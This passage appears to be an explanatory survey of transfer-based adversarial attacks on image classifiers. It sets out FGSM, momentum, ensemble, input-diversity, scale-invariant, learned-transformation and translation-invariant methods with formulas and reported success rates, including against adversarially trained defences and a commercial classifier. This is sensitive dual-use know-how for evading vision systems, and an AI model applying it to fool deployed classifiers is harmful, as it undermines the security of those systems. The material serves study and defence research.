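# Transferable adversarial examples in image classification: input-diversity, translation-invariant and intermediate-level attacks

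## How transfer attacks work, and why strong ordinary attacks transfer badly

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, the change is usually a faint pattern added to the pixels. A person still sees the same object, but the network outputs a different label. Many such images also fool networks that were not used to make them, a tendency researchers call transferability. This matters for security because an attacker can prepare an image on their own model and then use it against a system whose workings they cannot see.

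In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and found that such images transfer between networks. Much of their evidence came from small networks that read handwritten digits. Images made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a network with layers of 100 units to misclassify 20.3% of training digits that it otherwise classified correctly. Random noise with a larger average size caused it no errors. Some adversarial examples still transferred when the two networks were trained on separate halves of the digits.

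### Surrogates, victims and the perturbation budget

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an image on one model, the surrogate, to fool another, the victim. An attacker has white-box access to a model if they can read its parameters and compute its gradients, and black-box access if they cannot. Some black-box attacks query the victim repeatedly and adjust the image according to the scores or labels it returns. A transfer attacker instead makes all adjustments using the surrogate and gives the victim only the finished image.

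An untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong label, and a targeted attack a particular one, such as "sea lion" for a photograph of a pug. The figures below are for untargeted attacks unless a passage mentions targets. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies. Most experimenters start from photographs that all the tested models classify correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not inflate the rate.

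The perturbation budget ε keeps the change small by limiting how much the attacker may raise or lower any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Papers in this field mostly use 15 or 16, about 6% of the scale. Formally, ε bounds the L∞ norm of the perturbation, which is its largest absolute entry. It doesn't limit how many pixels change, and the attacks below change nearly all of them.

### What the attacker computes

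An image classifier passes the pixels through a long series of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly each filter responds at each position. ReLU units between these layers replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Many networks, including the ResNet family, consist of residual blocks. Each block computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, which travels around the block along a "skip connection". The last layer gives one score, or logit, for each label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

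The loss J measures how badly the network does on the true label y. It is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through every layer, and the result is a gradient: for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel grew brighter. In training, engineers use gradients to adjust the network's weights and lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it, which gives a constrained problem:

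$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; J(x^{adv}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the original image and x^adv the altered one. In a transfer attack, the victim's J is what matters, but the attacker can differentiate only the surrogate's. An attack that solves the problem very well for the surrogate may therefore work poorly on the victim, and attacks made with the standard methods often do.

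### Three gradient sign methods

The oldest of these methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign function keeps the direction of each pixel's gradient and discards its size. This is optimal when the loss is linear in the pixels, because each pixel then adds its gradient times its change to the loss, independently of the others. The attacker therefore gains most by changing every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and a tiny contribution from each can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues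 argued that modern networks, built from parts such as ReLUs, behave linearly enough for the method to work on them too.

Linearity fails over longer distances, however, and the iterative version (I-FGSM) takes many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient after each. It first appeared, as the "basic iterative method", in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016):

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_\epsilon \{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \}$$

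The step size α is often one pixel value. Clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g and steps along the sign of that total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

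The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Dividing by it stops a step with unusually large gradients from dominating the others. The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. At μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. When Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2, transfer peaked at around 1.

A four-pixel example shows how FGSM and I-FGSM differ. Suppose the pixel values are 120, 64, 200 and 33, and the surrogate's gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3). With ε = 15, FGSM changes them in a single step to 135, 49, 215 and 18. Every pixel changes by 15, even the third, whose gradient is weakest. I-FGSM with a step of 1 changes them to 121, 63, 201 and 32, then computes a new gradient there, say (0.2, 0.05, −0.15, −0.1). The second and third signs have flipped, so the next step gives 122, 64, 200 and 31, which puts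 the second and third pixels back at their original values.

MI-FGSM takes the same first step, because its total starts at zero. At the second step it divides the new gradient by 0.5, the sum of its absolute values, to get (0.4, 0.1, −0.3, −0.2), and adds this to the old gradient, whose absolute values already sum to 1. The total is (0.8, −0.1, −0.2, −0.5), and the pixels become 122, 62, 200 and 31. The second pixel keeps going down because its new gradient is weaker than its old one, while the third turns back because its new gradient is stronger.

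### The overfitting puzzle

Taking more steps clearly improves an attack on the surrogate itself, but the same is not true of transfer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), using 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images. They attacked the network Inception-v3 with ε = 15, using a step size of 1 and about 18 steps for the iterative methods, then tested the resulting images on other networks.

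| Attack on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% | 4.7% |

I-FGSM almost always fools its own surrogate, but only about one in seven of its images fools Inception-v4, a closely related network. The cruder FGSM fails on the surrogate a third of the time but transfers better. Xie and colleagues compare this to overfitting in model training, where a network memorises quirks of its training data and then does poorly on new data. In their account, I-FGSM overfits by greedily following the surrogate's gradient into a "poor local maximum", where the loss is high because of details peculiar to that network's parameters. FGSM underfits because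 its single straight step of length ε follows the shape of the loss too loosely.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already reported that the more reliably a method fools its source model, the less well its images transfer. It offered overfitting to "specific network parameters" as one possible explanation but did not study it further. The size of the effect depends on how transfer is measured. Among images that had fooled the source model, an Inception-v3, the share that also fooled Inception-v4 was 47% for FGSM, 33% for the basic iterative method and 9% for an iterative attack that aims at the least likely label. Inception-v4's error rates on all 1,000 altered images were 45%, 42% and 27%. The second measure includes photographs that Inception-v4 would have misclassified unaltered, and the paper's standard Inception-v3 misclassifies about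 a fifth of clean images. Including them narrows the gaps between the methods and nearly eliminates the one between FGSM and the basic iterative method.

Varying only the number of steps in the attack gives better evidence of overfitting. Dong and colleagues ran I-FGSM on Inception-v3 with 1 to 10 steps at ε = 16, and its success against other networks gradually fell as the steps increased, while MI-FGSM kept a high rate. With ten steps, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 22.8% of the time and MI-FGSM 48.8%, compared with 28.2% for single-step FGSM. However, I-FGSM transferred slightly better than FGSM in two of the study's twelve pairings of normally trained networks, both with Inception-v3 as the victim.

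*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) shows what a poor local maximum might look like. The paper maps the labels that five networks gave a photograph of an anemone fish as the image moved along two directions in pixel space. The region that VGG-16 labelled correctly contained a small hole where its labels were wrong. The other four networks had no hole there. An attack that stops inside such a hole fools only VGG-16. Dong and colleagues think momentum works by carrying the image out of such holes, and they found that successive updates point in more similar directions in MI-FGSM than in I-FGSM.

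They also mention that MI-FGSM may use more of its budget than I-FGSM and so produce a larger perturbation, because steady updates add up, whereas updates that keep reversing cancel out, as they did for two pixels in the worked example. This could account for some of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM. It cannot explain the lead over FGSM, which pushes practically every pixel to the limit and so already produces about the largest perturbation the budget allows, so the direction of the perturbation must matter as well.

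Momentum reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a test reported in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), raising MI-FGSM from 10 to 300 steps on a ResNet-50 surrogate lowered its success against Inception-v3 from 34.5% to 30.4%. The problem is also not limited to the networks of 2017. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) re-ran the three methods from ResNet-50 at ε = 16. Against VGG-16, FGSM reached 54.6%, I-FGSM 36.5% and MI-FGSM 57.9%. Against Swin, a vision transformer (which relates patches of the image to one another instead of relying on convolutions), the rates were 19.4%, 15.7% and 28.1%. The methods rank in the same order as in the older table, though MI-FGSM beat FGSM by only 3.3 percentage points against VGG-16.

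The last column of that table concerns adversarial training, in which engineers add adversarial examples to a network's training data so that it learns to resist them. Kurakin and colleagues replaced half the images in each training batch with one-step adversarial versions. At ε = 16, this raised Inception-v3's accuracy under a one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, but its accuracy under the iterative least-likely-label attack was still only 1.5%. They argued that the defence still gave some protection against black-box attackers, because the iterative images that beat it also transferred worst. That protection lasts only as long as strong attacks transfer badly. The network in the table was trained with a later variant, ensemble adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples made on other models. None of the three attacks has much success against it when run on a single surrogate.

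### Attacking several surrogates at once

If attacks transfer badly because they overfit to one network, an obvious remedy is to use more networks. Liu and colleagues introduced ensemble attacks because they hypothesised that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They averaged the softmax probabilities of four surrogate networks, optimised the image against that average, and tested it on a fifth, held-out network.

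Untargeted images made this way left the held-out network with an accuracy of 0% to 6%, depending on the network, compared with 5% to 39% when the images came from a single surrogate. The gain was larger for targeted attacks. Other networks assigned the chosen label to at most 4% of images made from one surrogate, but to between 11% and 46% of those made from four.

These tests used only 100 photographs and allowed large changes. The untargeted ensemble images had a root-mean-square distortion of about 17 pixel values, and the targeted ones about 30. Later papers adopted a bound of ε = 16, which limits root-mean-square distortion to at most 16, so the near-perfect transfer does not carry over to the usual conditions.

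Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose model and training data they did not know. Clarifai gave 57% of the targeted images made on VGG-16 alone labels unrelated to their true content, and gave 2% labels close to the target. For images made on the four-network ensemble, the shares were 76% and 18%. Clarifai used its own set of labels, so the researchers had to judge by eye which labels were close to the target.

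How to combine the surrogates turned out to matter. Dong and colleagues proposed fusing the logits, the raw scores before the softmax:

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x)$$

where l_k(x) are the logits of the k-th surrogate and the weights w_k add up to 1. The attacker then computes one softmax and one loss from the fused scores. The alternatives are to average the probabilities, as Liu and colleagues had done, or to average the losses. With Inception-v3 held out and three other networks as surrogates, MI-FGSM succeeded 87.9% of the time with fused logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. Logits also won in the other three hold-out tests with this attack.

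Dong and colleagues attribute the advantage to the finer detail that logits preserve, but the algebra suggests a more specific reason. When a surrogate is almost certain of the right label, its softmax output barely changes with its logits. Under either alternative, that surrogate then contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even though the attack has yet to fool it. With fused logits, the error signal reaches every surrogate in proportion to its weight, however confident that surrogate is.

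Ensembles also helped against adversarially trained victims. MI-FGSM fooled one such network 15.2% of the time when Inception-v3 was the only surrogate, and 40.3% of the time with six surrogates, two of them adversarially trained. The same team won the untargeted attack contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference by running ten steps of MI-FGSM on the fused logits of eight surrogates. The organisers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence.

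Ensemble attacks can improve on equal weights. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, pointed out that the surrogates' gradients can differ widely, which may lead the attack to a poor optimum, and they improved transfer by reducing that variance. Experiments in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) showed that diversity among the surrogates was crucial, whereas extra iterations did not help MI-FGSM.

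### Four places to intervene

Dong and colleagues compared crafting an adversarial image to training a model. The image is the model being trained, the surrogates are its training data, and success on an unseen victim is performance on new data. In this analogy, momentum is a better optimiser and an ensemble is a larger training set. The analogy leaves open what to do with a single surrogate, which may well be all an attacker has, since several good and distinct networks for the same task are not always available. The next four techniques are meant to improve transfer from one surrogate, and each changes a different part of the I-FGSM loop.

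In an input-diversity attack, the attacker computes the gradient at each step on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image, much as engineers vary training photographs to keep a network from memorising them. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) designed the translation-invariant attack with defended models in mind, in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. This attack blurs the gradient with a fixed kernel before taking the sign.

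The intermediate-level attack changes the objective. It starts from a finished adversarial example and enlarges its effect on the feature maps of one hidden layer, whereas earlier attacks used only the loss on the final output. Linear backpropagation and the related skip gradient method change the backward pass and leave the forward pass as it was. Linear backpropagation computes the gradient as if some ReLUs were absent, and the skip gradient method shrinks the part of the gradient that flows through the residual modules. Both methods deliberately depart from the surrogate's true gradient, and the resulting adversarial examples transfer better.

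## Random resizing and padding: the input-diversity attack

Xie and colleagues took the idea for their input-diversity attack (DI) from data augmentation, the practice of cropping, rotating or resizing training images to reduce overfitting. DI works like I-FGSM, except that it often feeds the surrogate a transformed copy of the image.

Crafting an adversarial image can be compared to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data. Varying the surrogate then corresponds to data augmentation. DI varies it indirectly by applying a random resizing T before the surrogate f. The combination f(T(x)) is itself a classifier, about as accurate as f but with different responses to individual pixels, so an attacker with one network can act as if they had many. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, later named this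 "model augmentation" and specified that T must leave the loss roughly unchanged.

Xie and colleagues also drew on work about defences. Simple transformations often make an ordinary adversarial example harmless, and some of the same researchers had previously used random resizing and padding to protect networks. For the attack, they used transformed images as hard cases to optimise against. They also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing and padding gave the best transfer.

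### One step of the attack

The original experiments used images of 299 by 299 pixels. At each step, with probability p, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw a random size from 299 to 329 pixels and enlarge the image to that size.
2. Place the enlarged image at a random position in a frame of 330 by 330 pixels and fill the remaining border with zeros.
3. Feed the result to the surrogate, compute the loss for the true label, and backpropagate to the pixels of the 299-pixel image.
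4. Move the 299-pixel image one step along the sign of that gradient, clip it to the budget and throw the copy away.

With probability 1 − p, the attacker skips the first two operations and takes an ordinary I-FGSM step.

If the random size is 310, there are 20 spare rows and 20 spare columns to pad. A second random draw might put 6 of the rows above the picture and 14 below. A pixel from row 150 then sits near row 162, in a picture about 4% larger. A person would hardly notice the change, but the perturbation now reaches the surrogate's filters at a different scale and alignment. The possible sizes and positions give about 11,400 copies in total.

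The gradient can pass back through both operations. Each pixel of the enlarged picture is a copy or a weighted average of nearby original pixels, so the chain rule returns its gradient to those pixels with the same weights. The border does not depend on the image and contributes nothing. In symbols, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_\epsilon \{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(T(x_t; p), y)) \}$$

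where T(x_t; p) is the transformed copy with probability p and x_t itself otherwise. Adding momentum gives the version that later papers call DIM:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(T(x_t; p), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(T(x_t; p), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_\epsilon \{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1}) \}$$

The older attacks are special cases of this rule. Setting p = 0 removes the transformations and gives MI-FGSM, while setting μ = 0 removes the momentum and gives DI. Setting both to zero gives I-FGSM, which becomes FGSM if the attacker takes a single step of size ε. DI and DIM compute one gradient per step, as I-FGSM does, so the random resizing and padding add almost no computation.

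### The difference from expectation over transformation

An earlier attack had already used random transformations, for another purpose. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted to make objects that stay adversarial when someone photographs them from different angles and in different light. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

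$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_{target} \mid t(x'))\right] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Here t is a transformation drawn from a chosen distribution T, d measures the visible difference from the original, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The attacker estimates the averages by sampling new transformations at every step. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 rendered views. They 3D-printed a turtle that Inception-v3 labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

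Athalye and colleagues had full access to the network they were attacking, and their goal was to make adversarial examples that survive transformations. Xie and colleagues instead used transformations to reduce overfitting, so that their examples would fool networks they could not see. They also point out that DI does not compute an expectation over transformations, since each step uses a single randomly transformed copy of the image.

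Momentum makes this last point less important, because the gradient from one random copy is a noisy estimate of the average gradient over all copies, and momentum averages such estimates across steps. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) accordingly uses one formula, which maximises an expected loss over transformations, for transfer attacks that optimise an image on surrogates. The choice of transformations is a more important difference. Athalye and colleagues modelled the transformations their objects would actually undergo, whereas most victim models in a DI attack never resize or pad anything.

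### Results with one surrogate

Adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 14.8% of the time with I-FGSM, 35.5% with DI, and 36.6% with momentum alone. DIM, which combines DI with momentum, reached 63.9%. Its 49-point gain over I-FGSM is larger than the sum of the two separate gains, so momentum and random copies probably correct different faults. All four attacks fooled Inception-v3 99.9% of the time.

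Of the four surrogates that Xie and colleagues tried, ResNet-152 produced the DIM images that transferred best:

| Attack on ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 (surrogate) | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.2% | 34.4% | 28.5% | 27.1% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| I-FGSM | 99.1% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 14.9% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
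| DI | 99.2% | 53.8% | 49.0% | 44.8% | 13.0% | 6.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.0% | 50.1% | 44.1% | 42.2% | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| DIM | 99.2% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 74.8% | 35.2% | 19.0% |

Adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool. From a single surrogate, the highest success rate any of these attacks reached against such a network was the 35.2% in the table, and DIM images made on Inception-v3 fooled the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 only 7.0% of the time. Without momentum, DI was barely better than FGSM against these networks when ResNet-152 was the surrogate, and slightly worse when Inception-v3 was.

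Random resizing and padding also helped the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is outside the fast gradient sign family. Instead of taking signed steps, this attack searches for a small perturbation by weighing the perturbation's size against the loss. When Xie and colleagues added randomly resized and padded copies to the attack, its transfer success rate from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 rose from 11.4% to 33.0% on 1,000 images.

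### Several surrogates, and the choice of p

To fool adversarially trained networks more often, Xie and colleagues averaged the logits of six networks when generating the images, then tested the images on a seventh. DIM fooled normally trained held-out networks 71% to 81% of the time and adversarially trained ones 39% to 45% of the time.

Random copies were especially useful against the adversarially trained networks in this test. DI without momentum fooled them 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 16% to 26% for MI-FGSM. With a single surrogate, MI-FGSM had done better. The order may have reversed because the study included three adversarially trained networks, so whenever one was held out, the other two were among the surrogates. An attacker who has only normally trained networks should expect lower success rates.

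The random copies reduced success on the surrogates themselves. Averaged over the seven tests, DIM fooled the six-network ensemble about 92% of the time and MI-FGSM about 97%. As the probability p increased from 0 to 1, success rose on held-out networks and fell on the surrogates. Even a small p produced much of the gain in transfer and reduced success on the surrogates only slightly. Xie and colleagues used p = 0.5 in most experiments but recommended p = 1 against a victim unlike any network the attacker has.

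They also varied the number of steps from 15 to 31. DI kept improving as the number of steps increased, on both the surrogates and the held-out networks. Extra steps had made plain I-FGSM transfer worse, so this is good evidence that the random copies reduce overfitting, although the earlier I-FGSM tests used a single surrogate. For DIM, extra steps helped against normally trained victims but not against adversarially trained ones.

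### The NIPS 2017 competition test

Xie and colleagues rebuilt part of the NIPS 2017 contest, which a team using MI-FGSM had won. They used 5,000 images to attack the three best defence entries and three of the organisers' baseline models. As in the contest, they chose the perturbation budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixel values. They copied the winners' settings, including the eight-surrogate ensemble, and set p to 0.4. DIM's average success rate was 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the winning entry's method.

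That average combines two kinds of test. All three baseline models were also in the attacking ensemble, so the attacker had white-box access to half of the victims. Separating the two halves changes the picture:

| Attack | TsAIL (1st) | iyswim (2nd) | Anil Thomas (3rd) | Mean of the three defences | Mean of the three surrogates | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 97.9% | 62.4% |
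| DI | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 93.2% | 68.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 35.7% | 97.1% | 66.4% |
| DIM | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 51.4% | 94.5% | 73.0% |

DIM's reported average success rate was 73.0%, 6.6 points higher than MI-FGSM's. On the defences alone, DIM succeeded only about half the time, but its lead over MI-FGSM was nearly 16 points.

The size of the improvement depended on the defence. DIM beat MI-FGSM by 24 points against iyswim, the earlier defence based on random resizing and padding. Here DI optimised the attack under the same kind of transformation that the defence would apply, much as EOT does. The margin was 18 points against Anil Thomas, an entry that compressed, rotated, shifted and zoomed the image. It was only 5 points against TsAIL, which removed the perturbation with a denoising network, and DI without momentum did slightly better than DIM.

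### More sizes, fainter copies

DI stays within a narrow range of sizes, and each gradient comes from only one copy. Later attacks have relaxed both restrictions.

According to Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs…*, DI's range is narrow because a much larger image would distort the surrogate's output. DI gives the surrogate a 330-pixel image where it normally receives 299 pixels. Zou and colleagues shrank each padded copy back to 299 pixels, which let them use far larger frames. They also transformed the image at every step instead of with probability p.

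The larger frames made transfer worse on their own. They helped only when the attacker also blurred the gradient, as the translation-invariant attack does, and only up to a frame of about 520 pixels. Zou and colleagues attribute this to stripes in the gradient, which appear because resizing leaves some rows and columns of pixels with a gradient of zero. They argue that a striped gradient loses less information when blurred. Their diversity-ensemble method (DEM) fuses the logits of five copies of the image at every step, using frames of 340 to 500 pixels.

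The scale-invariant method (SIM) of Lin and colleagues changes pixel values instead of image size. At each step, the attacker makes five copies of the image by dividing every pixel value by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and averages the gradients from the copies. To check that such copies meet the condition for model augmentation, Lin and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0. The average loss of four networks stayed nearly flat for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The attack's smallest factor, 1/16 or about 0.06, is below the range they tested.

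Both methods use five copies of the image per step, so they can be compared fairly on computation. Zou and colleagues combined each with momentum and gradient blurring, generated adversarial images on Inception-v3, and tested them against an adversarially trained Inception-v3. The attack succeeded 70.1% of the time with five image sizes and 48.4% with five intensity levels. At least in that setting, changing the image's geometry helped more than changing its intensity.

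### Borrowed images and rearranged blocks

*Admix* (2021) adapts mixup, an augmentation that trains a network on blends of two images and of their labels. The attacker adds a faint copy of a picture from another category to the image before computing the gradient, but keeps the original label. The perturbation then has to work on the surrogate despite the added picture, which does not appear in the final adversarial image.

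All these transformations apply uniformly to the whole image. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) introduces the *structure invariant attack* (SIA), which instead splits the image into blocks and applies a separate random transformation to each. One block might be flipped while its neighbour is rescaled. This preserves the overall layout but allows many more possible copies, because each block varies independently. The attacker averages the gradients from several such copies.

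Block shuffle and rotation (BSR), from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023), also breaks up the image's layout. The paper starts from the observation that networks rely on different parts of the same picture, which heatmaps can show. If the attacker keeps moving and rotating blocks of the image, the perturbation cannot depend on the regions most important to one network staying in place. In sample images, the surrogate's and the victim's heatmaps were more alike for BSR than for other attacks, but these visual examples do not establish that the similarity causes the better transfer.

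### Choosing transformations, or sampling many

*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) found that the best transformation differs between images and changes during the attack. Trying every sequence of transformations is impractical because even five operations over ten steps give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences.

Learning to Transform (L2T) keeps a probability for each of about a hundred operations. At each step, the attacker draws ten pairs of operations, applies each pair to the image and averages the ten gradients. The attacker then raises the probability of operations that produced a high loss on the surrogate. This update uses the losses and needs no further pixel gradients.

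L2T favours transformations that give a high loss, which are those under which the perturbation already works well. This departs from the reasoning behind DI, because Xie and colleagues valued transformed images for being hard for the attacker. ATTA, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues describe in their 2026 benchmark, instead trains a network to find the transformation that most weakens the perturbation.

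Zhu and colleagues tested the parts of L2T separately, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Using two operations per copy instead of one raised average success from 80.9% to 89.0%, while using five added only another 2.3 points. Increasing the number of copies from 1 to 20 raised average success from 75.7% to 91.1%, and further copies added little. Removing the scaling operations reduced success far more than removing mixing or translation. Replacing the learned probabilities with random choice reduced success by at least 31 points in every test.

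*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more recent attack, operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS), which nevertheless does very well with random choices. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient on the current image, then makes several copies with different random noise and passes each copy through several randomly chosen operators. These operators combine up to four basic transformations, including DI's resizing and SIM's scaling. The noise can be up to three times the perturbation budget, but it is used only to calculate gradients and is not added to the finished image. The attacker averages all the gradients and takes an ordinary momentum step.

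Guo and colleagues justify OPS by treating each noisy or transformed version of the surrogate as a neighbouring model, and they argue that the victim lies in the same neighbourhood. Their distance measure is weak support for this because it compares only the average loss of two models, so two accurate networks count as close even if they are vulnerable to entirely different perturbations. The case for OPS therefore rests on its results.

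Those results come at a much higher price than DI's:

| Attack | What the surrogate sees at each step | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|
| DI, DIM | The image, or one resized and padded copy | 1 |
| SIM | Five copies of decreasing intensity | 5 |
| DEM | Five copies made with different frame sizes | 5 |
| Admix, SIA, BSR | Several mixed or block-transformed copies | 1 per copy |
| L2T | Ten copies, each altered by two operations | 10 |
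| OPS | The image and 25 to 900 noisy, transformed copies | 26 to 901 |

One benefit of the extra gradients is stability. Wang and colleagues note that random transformations add variance to the gradient, and that averaging over many transformed copies reduces it. DI averages gradients only through momentum.

In Guo and colleagues' tests with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, OPS with 26 gradients per step beat L2T on all seven victim models, by 0.1 to 7.1 points. This doesn't settle whether learned or random choice is better, because OPS used 2.6 times as many gradients and a different pool of operations. Adding gradients also brings diminishing returns. Against ViT, a vision transformer, OPS reached 58.7% with 260 gradients in total, 71.2% with 1,010 and 76.3% with 9,010. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) keeps the averaging of OPS, and therefore needs as many gradients, but replaces the signed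 step with one whose scaling factor for each pixel can only shrink over time.

The order changes when little computation is available, and Guo and colleagues found that DIM and DEM both outperformed OPS at comparable running times. They attribute this to small random samples often leaving out random resizing and padding, which is more effective than most of the operators in their pool.

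## Smoothing the gradient: the translation-invariant attack

Even with random resizing and padding, adversarial images made on a single surrogate rarely fool adversarially trained networks. The translation-invariant attack (TI) fools them more often by blurring the surrogate's gradient before each step. Dong and colleagues derived the blur from an argument about shifted images. Other researchers had already used it without that argument, and experiments on image frequencies suggest it works for a different reason.

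### Where defended models look

Dong and colleagues began by applying class activation mapping, which produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that contribute most to the predicted label, to three ordinary networks and four defended ones. The ordinary networks relied on similar regions, while the defended ones relied on different regions. They attribute the difference to the defences, which either train the network on altered data or transform the image before classifying it.

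An ordinary attack uses the gradient at a single image, so the perturbation fits the regions the surrogate relies on for that image. If the victim relies on other regions, much of the perturbation may be wasted. Dong and colleagues therefore proposed optimising one perturbation for many slightly shifted copies of the image, which should tie it less closely to the surrogate's regions. The heatmaps motivate this idea but do not show that the difference in regions causes the poor transfer.

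The new objective is a weighted sum of losses:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, J(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here T_ij shifts the image by i pixels along one dimension and j along the other, where i and j each range from −k to k, and w_ij is the weight of that shift. The sum resembles expectation over transformation with shifts as the only transformation, but it covers all (2k+1)² shifts instead of a random sample. With k = 7, an attack needs 225 gradients per step, or 2,250 over ten steps.

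### From 225 gradients to one

Dong and colleagues found a way to approximate the sum with a single gradient. Let G(z) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of whatever image z the surrogate receives. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, J(T_{ij}(x), y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, \nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x), y)$$

Each term on the right measures how the loss on a shifted copy responds to the pixels of the unshifted image. A pixel at position (a, b) in the image sits at (a+i, b+j) in the copy, so its influence on the loss is the value of G at that new position. Collecting these values for every pixel amounts to shifting G back the other way:

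$$\nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x), y) = T_{-i,-j}\big(G(T_{ij}(x))\big)$$

Up to this point the derivation is exact, apart from pixels that the shift pushes over the edge, but it still requires G at every shifted copy. Dong and colleagues now assume that G barely changes when the image moves by a few pixels, so that G(T_ij(x)) ≈ G(x). This gives

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, T_{-i,-j}\big(G(T_{ij}(x))\big) \approx \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, T_{-i,-j}\big(G(x)\big) = W * G(x)$$

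The middle expression is a weighted average of shifted versions of one gradient, which is exactly what a convolution computes. The kernel W is a grid of 2k+1 by 2k+1 numbers that holds the weights in mirrored order, and the mirroring makes no difference when the kernel is symmetric. The iterative attack becomes

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_\epsilon \{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \}$$

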